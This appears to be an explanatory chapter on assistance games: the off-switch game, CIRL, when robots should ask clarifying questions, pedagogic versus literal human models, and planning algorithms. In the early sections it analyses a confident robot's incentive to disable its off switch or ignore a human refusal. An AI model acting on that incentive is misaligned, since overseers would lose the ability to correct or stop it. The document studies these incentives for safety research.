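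The result depends on how the robot explains the human's decision. Suppose the robot treats the person as part of the environment, so that being switched off is like being struck by lightning, with a fixed probability unrelated to U. If the chance of being allowed to proceed is 50%, waiting for permission to clear the papers is worth half of −2, or −1, so the robot would rather leave them. Under this model, waiting is never worth more than the better of acting and doing nothing, because a refusal is useful to the robot only as evidence about what the human wants.

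*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information. An imaginary player called Nature draws U from a probability distribution known to both sides, and only the human sees the result. This game has the same structure as CIRL with a single decision, and it shows that the guarantee applies to a robot whose belief about U matches the distribution U is actually drawn from.

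### When the person makes mistakes

A robot that is certain of U will wait only for a human who never errs, as in the last row of the table, because a robot that already knows the right action can only lose by letting someone else overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is hardly any doubt that the car should drive there safely, and the toddler cannot judge the driving, so it would be irresponsible to give them a big red off switch.

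For people between the toddler and the perfect judge, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use noisily rational choice. The human lets the action proceed with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

where β is the human's reliability, as before. (Their paper defines β the other way round, so that higher values mean more mistakes.) With β = 0.1, the user would wrongly refuse to have the papers cleared 27% of the time and wrongly agree 12% of the time, since errors are rarer when more is at stake. Asking this user is worth 3.4.

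If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is any decision by the human that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is how much the robot gains because corrections don't happen at random, and the second is how much it would lose if they did. In the first term, π′ measures how steeply the chance of permission rises with U, so it is large when the person can tell good actions from slightly worse ones. The case for waiting is stronger when the robot is more uncertain or the human is more discerning, and weaker when the robot strongly believes that the action is good or bad.

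The gain from asking can be negative because the robot must obey the answer. If it could ignore the answer, it would lose nothing by asking except time. For example, suppose the robot listed in the table as 95% sure the user would be glad asks a user who errs 10% of the time. If the user refuses, the robot is still 68% sure, and clearing the table is still worth slightly more than leaving it (0.36 against 0). A robot free to ignore the refusal would clear the table anyway. A working off switch removes that freedom, so a confident robot may prefer not to have one.

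Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain a designer should make a robot. In their version of the game, the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and the designer sets how much the robot trusts that signal. The robot produced the most value for the customer when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Exaggerating the noise beyond that point strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced its value to the customer. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it must decide which to propose, and it chooses poorly when it discounts its evidence.

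They also point out that the human can communicate with this robot only by pressing the switch. If the robot had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to proceed. The game has only one decision, so it leaves out what happens to the incentive as the robot learns, or when its model of the person is wrong.

### A price on each question

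In the off-switch game, waiting for the human loses no reward. But a real user has to stop what they are doing, look at the papers and answer. If this interruption is as bad as losing 2 units of reward, the robot that is 60% sure should still ask, because asking gains it 6 units, or 4.6 if the user errs one time in ten. The robot that is 95% sure should clear the table without asking, because asking would gain it at most 1 unit, which is less than the 2 lost by interrupting.

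The same comparison can tell a robot when to end a series of questions. Bıyık and colleagues give every query Q a cost c(Q), which can stand for the time it takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot looks for the query with the highest value of

information gain of Q − c(Q)

and stops asking when even the best one is negative.

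In the earlier example with two equally likely goals and answers that are 95% reliable, the first question gained 0.71 bits and the second 0.17. If the robot asks only when a question would gain more than 0.2 bits, it asks one and stops. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, it would ask at least two.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that although this rule considers only the next question, it never makes the robot stop before a series of questions that would be worth asking as a whole. The total information from any such series is the sum of what each question adds to those before it. Because information gain has diminishing returns, no question adds more at its place in the series than it would if the robot asked it now. If no question asked now would provide enough information to justify the burden of asking it, then no question in the series would either, so the series as a whole isn't worth asking.

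Like the 63% guarantee, the proof covers only lists that the robot fixes in advance. In the example, the second question loses about 0.03 bits on average after its cost, but 9.5% of the time its answer contradicts the first, and a third question then gains 0.71 bits for 0.2. A robot that asks the second question, and continues only if the answers conflict, therefore comes out ahead by

−0.033 + 0.095 × 0.514 = 0.015 bits

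So in this example the rule makes the robot stop a little too early, with only a tiny loss. Looking only one question ahead saves a lot of computing, but the rule isn't strictly optimal for a robot that can change its plans.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule in simulation, with a cost that favours questions about one thing at a time:

c(Q) = ε − (largest difference in any feature) + (next largest difference)

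The direct route and the detour differ by 2 in distance and by 1 in speed, so comparing them has a cost of ε − 1. If they differed by 2 in distance and had the same speed, the cost would be ε − 2. To set ε, the researchers simulated 100 users and found the value that would have made the robot stop once its estimate of θ had levelled off. With 100 new users, the robot stopped close to the point that maximized total information minus total cost in all four domains.

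This test favoured the robot because it was scored on the quantity it was maximising. Setting ε also required knowing each simulated user's true θ, which no designer knows for real customers. In the studies with people, every participant answered a fixed number of questions, so none of them used a robot that stopped by this rule. Habibian and colleagues came closer to such a test by letting people decide when the robot had learned enough.

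### Bits are not reward

Using bits to set the threshold for asking a question has the weakness that Ellis and colleagues criticised in information gain, because an answer can be informative without changing what the robot does. An answer that provides very few bits can also prevent a disaster.

Suppose the robot has no idea whether its user prefers green or black tea, and there is only black tea in the house. A reliable answer would give it a full bit of information but wouldn't change which tea it makes. Now suppose it is about to use a cup from the back of the cupboard. It is 99% sure that the cup is ordinary, in which case using it is worth +10, but there is a 1% chance that the cup is a fragile heirloom, in which case using it is worth −500.

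| Question | Information gain | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you prefer green or black tea?" | 1 bit | 0 |
| "May I use this cup?" | 0.08 bits | 5 |

Using the cup without asking is worth 4.9 units of reward, and asking someone who knows raises this to 9.9. If the robot asked only when it expected to gain more than 0.2 bits of information, it would ask about the tea and not about the cup. If it instead asked only when it expected the answer to raise the reward by more than 1 unit, it would ask about the cup and not about the tea, as any user would want.

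The score that Ellis and colleagues proposed reduces the first kind of mistake. To avoid the second, the robot needs to know how bad the bad outcome is and how likely it is to face the choice, so it has to plan its questions and actions together.

### One policy, or learning first and acting later

In many systems, one module uses questions or demonstrations to estimate what the person wants, and another acts on that estimate. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that an assistant should do both with a single policy, and Shah explained their reasons in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. He calls the separate arrangement reward learning and the combined one assistance. He credits the combined model to earlier work, including CIRL and work by Fern and colleagues, and describes the 2020 paper as an explanation of why the model is attractive.

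In the combined model, the robot's actions include asking, moving and waiting. As in CIRL, the robot learns about θ only because that helps it earn more reward for the human.

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, so a guess would probably be wrong, but the crust is the same for all three. A robot with a single policy can therefore make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and then finish the pie. Each step makes sense only as part of a plan that includes a future question, and a module that only acts can't form such a plan.

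We can illustrate the value of this with invented numbers. Suppose the right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 2, and all three fillings are equally likely. The crust and the filling each take an hour, and each hour Alice waits after coming home subtracts 2 from the total.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling and have the pie ready when Alice arrives | 4.7 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 6 |
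| Make the crust, ask when Alice arrives, then add the filling | 8 |

The robot gains by doing work that will be useful whatever the human answers, and by postponing the choice that depends on the answer. If it had put apples into the crust to save time, it would have made that choice before asking.

Once a separate learning phase has ended, the robot also has no reason to be careful about what it doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the well-known result that, in an ordinary Markov decision process, a robot that can learn nothing more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of its belief were the truth. If the cup robot comes across the papers after its learning phase, it acts only on the average of −2, so it leaves them where they are and misses the 6 units it would have gained by asking.

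Shah also argues that, although a robot can choose its questions actively under either arrangement, only the combined robot can limit them to matters it will encounter in carrying out its plans. Consider 40 things that could come up in the kitchen, such as spilled milk, a sleeping cat or a locked cupboard. Suppose each has a 5% chance of coming up, asking about it subtracts 1 unit of value, and knowing the answer adds 6 units if it does come up. Asking about one in advance has an expected value of 0.05 × 6 − 1 = −0.7, or −28 units for all 40. Asking about one only if it comes up has an expected value of 0.05 × (6 − 1) = 0.25, or 10 units for all 40. A robot confined to a learning phase would do best to ask about none of them, and would then have to guess when one came up.

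Waiting is a mistake if the user won't be there to answer later. With the same penalties, a robot whose user is about to leave for a week should ask in advance about anything with more than a one in six chance of happening. The combined robot can account for the user's absence because it plans over the whole period.

The 2020 paper also proves that an assistance problem is equivalent to reward learning if it has two phases, where the human only communicates with the robot in the first and the robot only acts in the second. Reward learning is therefore a special case of assistance, and the best assistance policy is never worse than the best reward learning policy. It is better only when delaying a question or an action helps. If the person will be unreachable as soon as the robot starts work, the two are equivalent.

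A separate learning phase does have practical advantages. Designers can examine the learned reward function before a robot acts on it, and planning is far easier because the acting module doesn't have to account for what it might learn. Shah also distinguishes what a system does from how its developers train it. Developers could use demonstrations and comparisons to train a system that behaves like either kind of robot, so using human feedback in training doesn't commit them to building one that learns and acts in separate phases.

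*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) is an early example of training a single policy. Two programs learned together, one playing the person and the other the assistant. Both received +1 for every object of the right class and −1 for any other object, and the assistant had to work out the right class while helping. In one experiment, the researchers hid more of the situation from the assistant to see whether it would seek information. The pair earned 4.7 points on average, 1.9 of them through the assistant. The assistant gathered information through its actions, without asking questions in words. Since it had trained with its partner, the result doesn't show how well it would work with a person it had never met.

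### Robots that ask too little or too much

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied when a household robot should ask questions over several days with the same or changing users. In the simulation, a robot helps a person from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. in twelve one-hour steps. At each step it sees part of what the person is doing and has a record of earlier days. It first infers the person's goal and may ask about it, then does the same for the concrete task that would help. It can ask only a limited number of questions, so asking one now may leave it unable to ask another later.

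The researchers simulated ten people, each with their own traits and routines, in five homes. In the easier version, each intention consisted of three pick-and-place tasks, and the robot saw the first task along with a description in words. In the harder version, each intention had five tasks with freer movements, and the robot saw only a video of the first task. The person, the home, both or neither could change from day to day.

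Robots that could ask generally gave better help than those that had to rely on inference. The difference was clearest in the harder version, where robots that only watched did poorly throughout. Robots that asked more often did not reliably do better. Two of the methods prompted a language model to decide whether to ask. The one given a few worked examples was accurate about tasks, but it asked more often than any other method and was weaker at recognising the person's goal. The one given no examples also asked a lot but benefited less from it. Two methods with trained decision rules were about as accurate with fewer questions. One used reinforcement learning with a penalty for asking, and the other treated a question as handing the decision to the person. Robots using these two methods tended to ask when they were uncertain and to rely on their records once those became informative.

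To compare methods that ask at different rates, He and colleagues propose a measure they call Clarification Utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that helps correctly 90% of the time and asks one question every two steps scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. A robot that never asks and helps correctly 70% of the time scores higher, at 0.7, even though it makes three times as many mistakes.

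This measure penalizes questions heavily. An extra question raises the score only if it improves the chance of helping correctly by more than the robot's current score. At a score of 0.7, a question raises the score only where the robot would otherwise have been right less than 30% of the time, even if the answer guarantees that the robot then helps correctly. The penalty also grows as the robot improves, although interruptions from a more competent robot are no more annoying.

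The measure counts all mistakes alike, too, which matters when some are much worse than others. Suppose a robot faces the choice about the papers again and again, at the original odds and with a user who never errs:

| What the robot always does | Accuracy | Questions per step | Clarification Utility | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the papers | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −2 |
| Leaves them | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
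| Asks | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

The robot with the best score does the most harm. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure penalizes every question equally, and suggest that later versions could weight questions about intentions and tasks differently. That would help, but the measure should also penalize some mistakes more than others. Until then, accuracy and the number of questions are more informative when reported separately, and they report both.

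Their results include an example of this. A method that prompts the model to reason about its uncertainty had strong Clarification Utility on several of the later days, but its average accuracy was lower than that of the two trained methods. Whether it asked too little depends on how serious its mistakes would have been for a real person. Experiments with simulated people can't establish that, or how many questions a day a real household would put up with.

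### Clarifying questions from language assistants

A chatbot faces the same decision whenever a request is ambiguous, and its training can push it towards guessing. Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge responses and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that RLHF discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions. It proposes assistance games as an alternative, because they account for the back-and-forth of conversation and the assistant's uncertainty about the goal.

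Suppose a user asks for a shorter version of a report, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that they want a one-page summary and a 40% chance that they want the full text with some cuts. The right version is worth 10 to them and the wrong one 2, so delivering the summary without asking is worth 6.8 on average. If the assistant asks which they meant, the user gets the right version but has to answer an extra message. If that message reduces the value by 1, asking is worth 9.

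The assistant should ask, but someone who rates only the next response sees a question instead of the report. If they give it a 3, training will favor guessing. If the rating covered the whole conversation, or in an assistance game, where the assistant is rewarded for the final outcome, asking would score 9 and guessing 6.8.

Changing what the rater likes doesn't solve this. Raters who appreciate being consulted might give every polite question a 9.5, and the model would then learn to ask even when it is 90% sure what the user wants. A guess is then worth 9.2 to the user, slightly more than the question. A question's value depends on the messages that follow it, and rating one response at a time leaves those out.

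The same source criticises autocomplete tools such as Copilot for a related reason. They predict what the user would do next, but an assistant's actions should complement the user's. Accurately predicting the next line of code saves some typing but doesn't help a programmer who is about to write the wrong function. A tool that only predicts can't ask whether that function is the one they need.

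## Interpreting answers from a person who is trying to teach

A user who carries a cup around an empty chair in front of the robot may be teaching it or just carrying tea. The robot's designer has to decide which the robot should expect.

### Four models, each built on the one before

Researchers usually describe teaching with a chain of four models:

1. The literal human pursues the task as if alone, with some errors.
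2. The literal robot assumes that it is watching a literal human and updates its belief accordingly.
3. The pedagogic human predicts what a literal robot will conclude and chooses actions with that in mind.
4. The pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching a pedagogic human.

The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the fridge. That would be true even if they had eaten all of it, but you conclude that some is left, because otherwise they would have said "all".

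A robot can reason about actions in the same way. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, becomes 67% confident that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the human is pedagogic, becomes certain, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

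### A belief that cannot rise far enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building game to argue that literal robots can be impossible to redirect. Two blocks are already stacked. The human places a third block, either at the side or on top, and then the robot places a fourth. The human wants either a low shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong block loses them 1.

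Let b be the robot's initial belief that the human wants the low shape, and suppose that the human places a block at the side. A perfectly reliable literal human who wants the low shape always does this. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the literal robot's new belief in the low shape is

b × 1 / [b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½] = 2b / (1 + b)

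If b is 0.25, the robot's belief that the person wants the low shape rises to 0.4. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes it. Assuming a more reliable human doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect reliability. Someone who wants the low shape but makes errors would place the block at the side less often, so the robot's belief would rise less.

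Starting on top doesn't help either, because the robot takes this as proof that the human wants the tall shape, adds a block at the side, and completes the tall shape again. The ceiling is above one half only if b is above 1/3. If b is lower, someone who wants the low shape can't get it, whatever they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

A ceiling of this kind appears whenever every action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another. If k actions are best for the human's goal and m for the alternative, the ceiling is

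m b / [m b + k (1 − b)]

In the block game, k is 1 and m is 2. If the two goals have exactly the same best actions, k equals m and the robot learns nothing.

### How expecting a teacher removes the ceiling

The literal robot's calculation is correct for literal humans. But half of the literal humans who want the tall shape start at the side, although starting on top would serve them just as well. If they all started on top, the robot could be sure that a person who put a block at the side wanted the low shape.

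The pragmatic robot reaches this interpretation by working out what a pedagogic human would do. That human expects to be dealing with a literal robot that sometimes errs. If this imagined robot has a reliability of β = 1 and b is 0.25, it follows a side block with another side block 40% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The human can therefore expect these rewards:

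| Human's move | Human wants the low shape | Human wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The best move is now different for each shape, so when the pragmatic robot sees a block at the side, it raises its belief in the low shape. The increase is larger when the robot models the human as more reliable. Its belief rises from 0.25 to 0.40 for a human with β = 1, to 0.86 for β = 5 and to 0.99 for β = 10.

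The solution depends on the imagined literal robot making errors. If it never erred, it would build the tall shape after either move, so the human would have no reason to prefer one and the choice would convey no information. If the imagined robot's β is 10 instead of 1, the human's two moves differ in value by only about 0.04 points. The human's own β must then be about 31, instead of 1.7, before the pragmatic robot's belief passes one half. A perfectly rational human would still act on so small a difference, but a real person would be unlikely to notice it.

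### When one round of reasoning is enough

The chain could continue with a human who anticipates the pragmatic robot, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that continuing it is unnecessary in what they call action-separable games, which meet two conditions. First, the best teaching actions for each goal must not be best for any other goal. Second, after any of these actions, the pair must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

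In these games, a perfectly rational pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot are an optimal pair. The human's first action reveals the goal to the robot without reducing the pair's reward, so they get as much reward as a fully informed pair would. No other policies could get more, so neither player has a reason to change policy.

The theorem applies to the block game, since the pair earns the maximum of 2 points for either shape. It doesn't apply to the game with paperclips and staples, because some humans in that game give up a little reward to teach. It also excludes games in which one action is the best signal for several goals.

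The paper plots the robots' beliefs for many combinations of initial belief and human reliability. The literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's belief approaches certainty as the human becomes more reliable, even from an initial belief of 0.01. These results were calculated from the equations, without human participants.

### A simulated kitchen

Fisac and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 with a simulated cooking task. A human and a robot prepare a meal from spinach, tomatoes and bread, and the human can't tell the robot which recipe they want. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions and fails to work out the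 recipe.

The researchers also calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes:

| Human's reliability | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the human makes many errors, because the robot can't rely on the signals, but it helps a lot when the human is more reliable. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) also reports substantial improvements when an artificial tutor teaches and an artificial learner expects to be taught.

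In the cooking calculations, every robot worked with exactly the kind of human it expected, so the results don't cover what happens when a pragmatic robot works with someone who isn't teaching, or who teaches in a way it doesn't expect.

### Do people teach when they have a reason to?

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned a bonus based on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but didn't know the goal.

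People who were showing a partner the goal tended to choose routes that made it clear early on, even though arriving there would have revealed it anyway. They did this in 1.82 out of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. They also swerved more on the way to one of the goals, which the researchers' model of teaching had not predicted.

The second experiment, with another 60 people, used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. People in the showing group also earned the points a learner would get on a different grid after watching them. They visited a wider range of safe colours than the other group and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to squares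 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group.

The two groups earned about the same number of points from their own moves (p = 0.80), so teaching barely lowered people's scores here, as in the block game. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that nobody was teaching, also learned the rewards better from the showing group. A literal robot can therefore learn more from a person who is teaching.

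These experiments support the claim that people will help a learner when they gain from its success. Both groups knew the goal or the safe colours, but only the showing group had a learner to help, and its members changed their behaviour. Since the researchers paid the showing group for the learner's results, the experiments don't show that people would make the same effort to help a robot if they gained nothing from its success.

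### Expecting the wrong kind of person

A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach can make two mistakes. The robot may treat a teacher as a literal human, or a literal human as a teacher. Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never better than the first in any game where the human and robot share the same payoff. Their proof ranks the four possible pairs in three steps:

- A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot's policy is the best response to teaching.
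- A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one, because the pedagogic human chooses actions to improve the result with that robot.
- A literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot's policy is the best response to someone who isn't teaching.

The block game gives an example. If a quarter of people want the low shape, the robot starts with the correct belief, and nobody makes errors, the average rewards are:

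| | Human is teaching | Human is not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.25 |
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The pragmatic robot does badly with literal humans because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. The robot takes this as a request for the low shape and spoils the result.

The theorem compares the two mistakes, but the right choice of robot depends on how many people teach, what people want, and whether the teachers behave as the model predicts. In this example, switching from the literal to the pragmatic robot gains 0.5 with a teacher and loses 0.25 with anyone else, so it is worthwhile if more than a third of people teach. If only one person in ten wanted the low shape, more than 78% would have to teach.

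Milli and Dragan tested this second point with the demonstrations from the coloured grid. Their robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach. It should have had a clear advantage with them, as it did when programs following the pedagogic model gave the demonstrations.

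One reason is that only 70% of those in the showing group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When the researchers simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

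Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a better model of people, one that mixed literal and pedagogic actions. The model predicted people's moves much more accurately, but the robot's guesses did not improve. Milli and Dragan also prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals. For example, if people wander regardless of which colours are safe, a model that includes wandering will predict their moves better without helping the robot work out which colours are safe.

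People watching the same demonstrations learned slightly more when they expected teaching. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) asked new participants to judge which colours were safe, and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to show them the answer. Being told this multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.14, while watching a demonstrator who really had been trying to teach multiplied them by 1.5. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, accuracy would rise to about 82% and 86% respectively. Most of the benefit came from the teacher's choice of actions, which a robot can also use if it interprets them literally.

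### The 2026 reply

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this criticism in a single paragraph and don't test their answer. They argue that a pragmatic robot reacts more strongly to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, which gives people more control over the outcome. They also say this reduces the overconfidence of literal robots.

The block game supports the point about control. The literal robot averages 1.5 points because everyone who wants the tall shape gets 2 and everyone who wants the low one gets 0, and those who want the low shape can do nothing to change this. With the pragmatic robot, anyone can get either shape. Comparing averages doesn't show this difference, which matters a lot if the robot's initial belief is wrong.

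But people can use this control only if they know how the robot will interpret their moves. Someone who wants the tall shape but doesn't know the convention will get the wrong shape half the time, whereas the literal robot would have built the right one. So the reply doesn't answer Milli and Dragan's objection for people who aren't teaching. The pragmatic robot can also be overconfident. If the human is literal, a block at the side means there is a 40% chance that they want the low shape, but a pragmatic robot that expects a perfectly reliable teacher is certain that they do.

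The case for the pragmatic robot would be stronger if people played repeatedly, because someone who got the wrong shape could start on top next time. An experiment with real players could test whether people would learn to do this.

The robot could also ask the human, although the block game doesn't allow it. Suppose the literal robot sees a block at the side and can ask "Low or tall?" Without an answer, it puts its block on top and expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, whereas with a reliable answer it gets 2. Asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.8 points, and it works whether or not the human was trying to teach.

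### Teaching in ways the robot doesn't expect

In the grid experiments, the demonstrators never saw the learner. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied what people do when they can watch it learn in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Eighteen people trained Sophie, a robot character in a video game, to bake a cake. They could send rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse, or attach a reward to a particular object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback and said that players couldn't tell Sophie what to do. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards.

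All but one of the players succeeded, and they adjusted their teaching along the way. Many tried attaching rewards to objects but stopped when this seemed to have no effect. The learning algorithm did in fact ignore which object a reward was attached to. Players also gave more rewards per action as training went on. In interviews, they said they had realised that their feedback was helping even when Sophie didn't react immediately. This supports the idea behind the pedagogic human, that people form a picture of how the learner works and teach accordingly.

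However, the players often meant something different from what the algorithm assumed. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as advice to pick it up. The algorithm treated these rewards as praise for what Sophie had just done. On average, almost 70% of the rewards were positive, and most players favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have been trying to encourage Sophie, or may have given up on negative rewards because she seemed to ignore them.

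These players had a financial reason to want Sophie to succeed, and they made an effort to help. Their example also shows why a robot can't infer much just from knowing that a person means well. A robot that expected teaching but took every reward as a judgement of its last action would still have misread the advice about the bowl. Thomaz and colleagues planned a new version of the game with a separate mouse button for guidance. The character would also look back and forth between objects when unsure what to do, so players could see where it needed help.

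## Computing a policy for large problems

The block game has only two goals and two moves, so we can work out its best policies by hand. A robot that helps someone cook a meal or build a house has to consider far more goals and plan many steps ahead, and the calculation soon becomes too large even for a computer.

### Why the number of options explodes

Like a full plan of questions, the robot's plan must specify what to do after every possible response from the human. If the robot and the human each have five actions, there are 5 one-step plans, 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 two-step plans, and about 4.7 × 10²¹ three-step plans.

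In CIRL, the planner has to find the human's policy as well as the robot's. At each step, the imaginary coordinator has to choose a human action for every possible goal θ. With 5 human actions and 10 possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ways to do this, and each additional goal multiplies that number by five.

### Working out the human's choice one goal at a time

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows how to avoid the coordinator's lists. A Bellman update calculates the value of a plan from the values of the plans that could follow it. The planner starts with the last step of the game and works backwards, so by the time it evaluates a robot plan, it has already calculated the value of every continuation under every θ.

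The human knows everything relevant, namely the state, θ and how the robot will respond. The planner can therefore calculate what each action is worth to a human with a particular θ:

Q(a_H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × V(s′, θ, a_H)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is the value of the plan the robot will follow after seeing a_H. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q, so the planner fills in that action and ignores the rest.

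The planner can do this for each goal separately because, under a given plan, the robot responds only to the action it sees, not to what the human would have done with a different goal. For 10 goals and 5 human actions, the planner calculates 50 values per robot plan instead of going through 9,765,625 lists. In the office-supply game, for example, a human with θ = 0.49 compares totals of 46.92, 51.00 and 45.08, so the planner fills in "one of each" and moves on to the next θ. The planner uses the robot's belief only at the end, to pick the plan with the highest average value over all the goals.

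Malik and colleagues prove that the robot's policy is still optimal. They also remove the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The planner can weight all the human's actions by exp(βQ), as in noisily rational choice, instead of assuming the human takes the best one. Since Q accounts for the robot's later behaviour, this describes a person who tries to teach and sometimes makes mistakes.

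They timed the method on a cooking game in which the human wants one of several recipes and the robot doesn't know which. With two ingredients, finding the robot's optimal policy took this long:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
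| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The researchers also built their update into approximate planners, which solved cooking games with up to seven ingredients, including one with about 10¹⁰ states. This was a large advance in 2018, but a real cook chooses among more than six dishes.

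In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. One used the CIRL solution and the other assumed, as in IRL, that nobody was teaching it. The robots did about equally well when there were two, three or four possible recipes. With five, the CIRL robot prepared the right one significantly more often, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it overall. These results favor pragmatic robots more than Milli and Dragan's results do. However, the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, and they describe the study as very preliminary.

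### A building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

The 2018 method still has to go through the goals one by one, which is impossible if the goal can be any house that someone might build. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues addressed this problem using a game based on Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The human sees a transparent blueprint of the goal house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the human's actions.

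The reward parameters θ specify the goal house block by block, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The pair earns 1 point for each correct placement or removal by either player and loses 1 for each mistake. The houses come from an earlier collection of buildings made by people, and the researchers kept separate sets for training and testing.

The game is manageable because houses follow regular patterns. Someone who has outlined three sides of a foundation almost certainly wants the fourth. An assistant can also do useful work, such as digging out the foundation, before it knows much about the goal. It has to leave decorations until it knows more.

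### The model of the builder

Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and look for the assistant's best response to it, rather than solving for both players' policies. This leaves an ordinary POMDP with no lists of human actions, but the human in it doesn't adapt to the assistant as the human in CIRL does. In the model they finally chose, the human plans moves as if the assistant will do nothing, which is much closer to a literal human than to a pedagogic one.

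To find a good model, they recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them with an experienced player helping. They then compared eight models, including these four:

| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions (cross entropy) | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
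| Imitation of the recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

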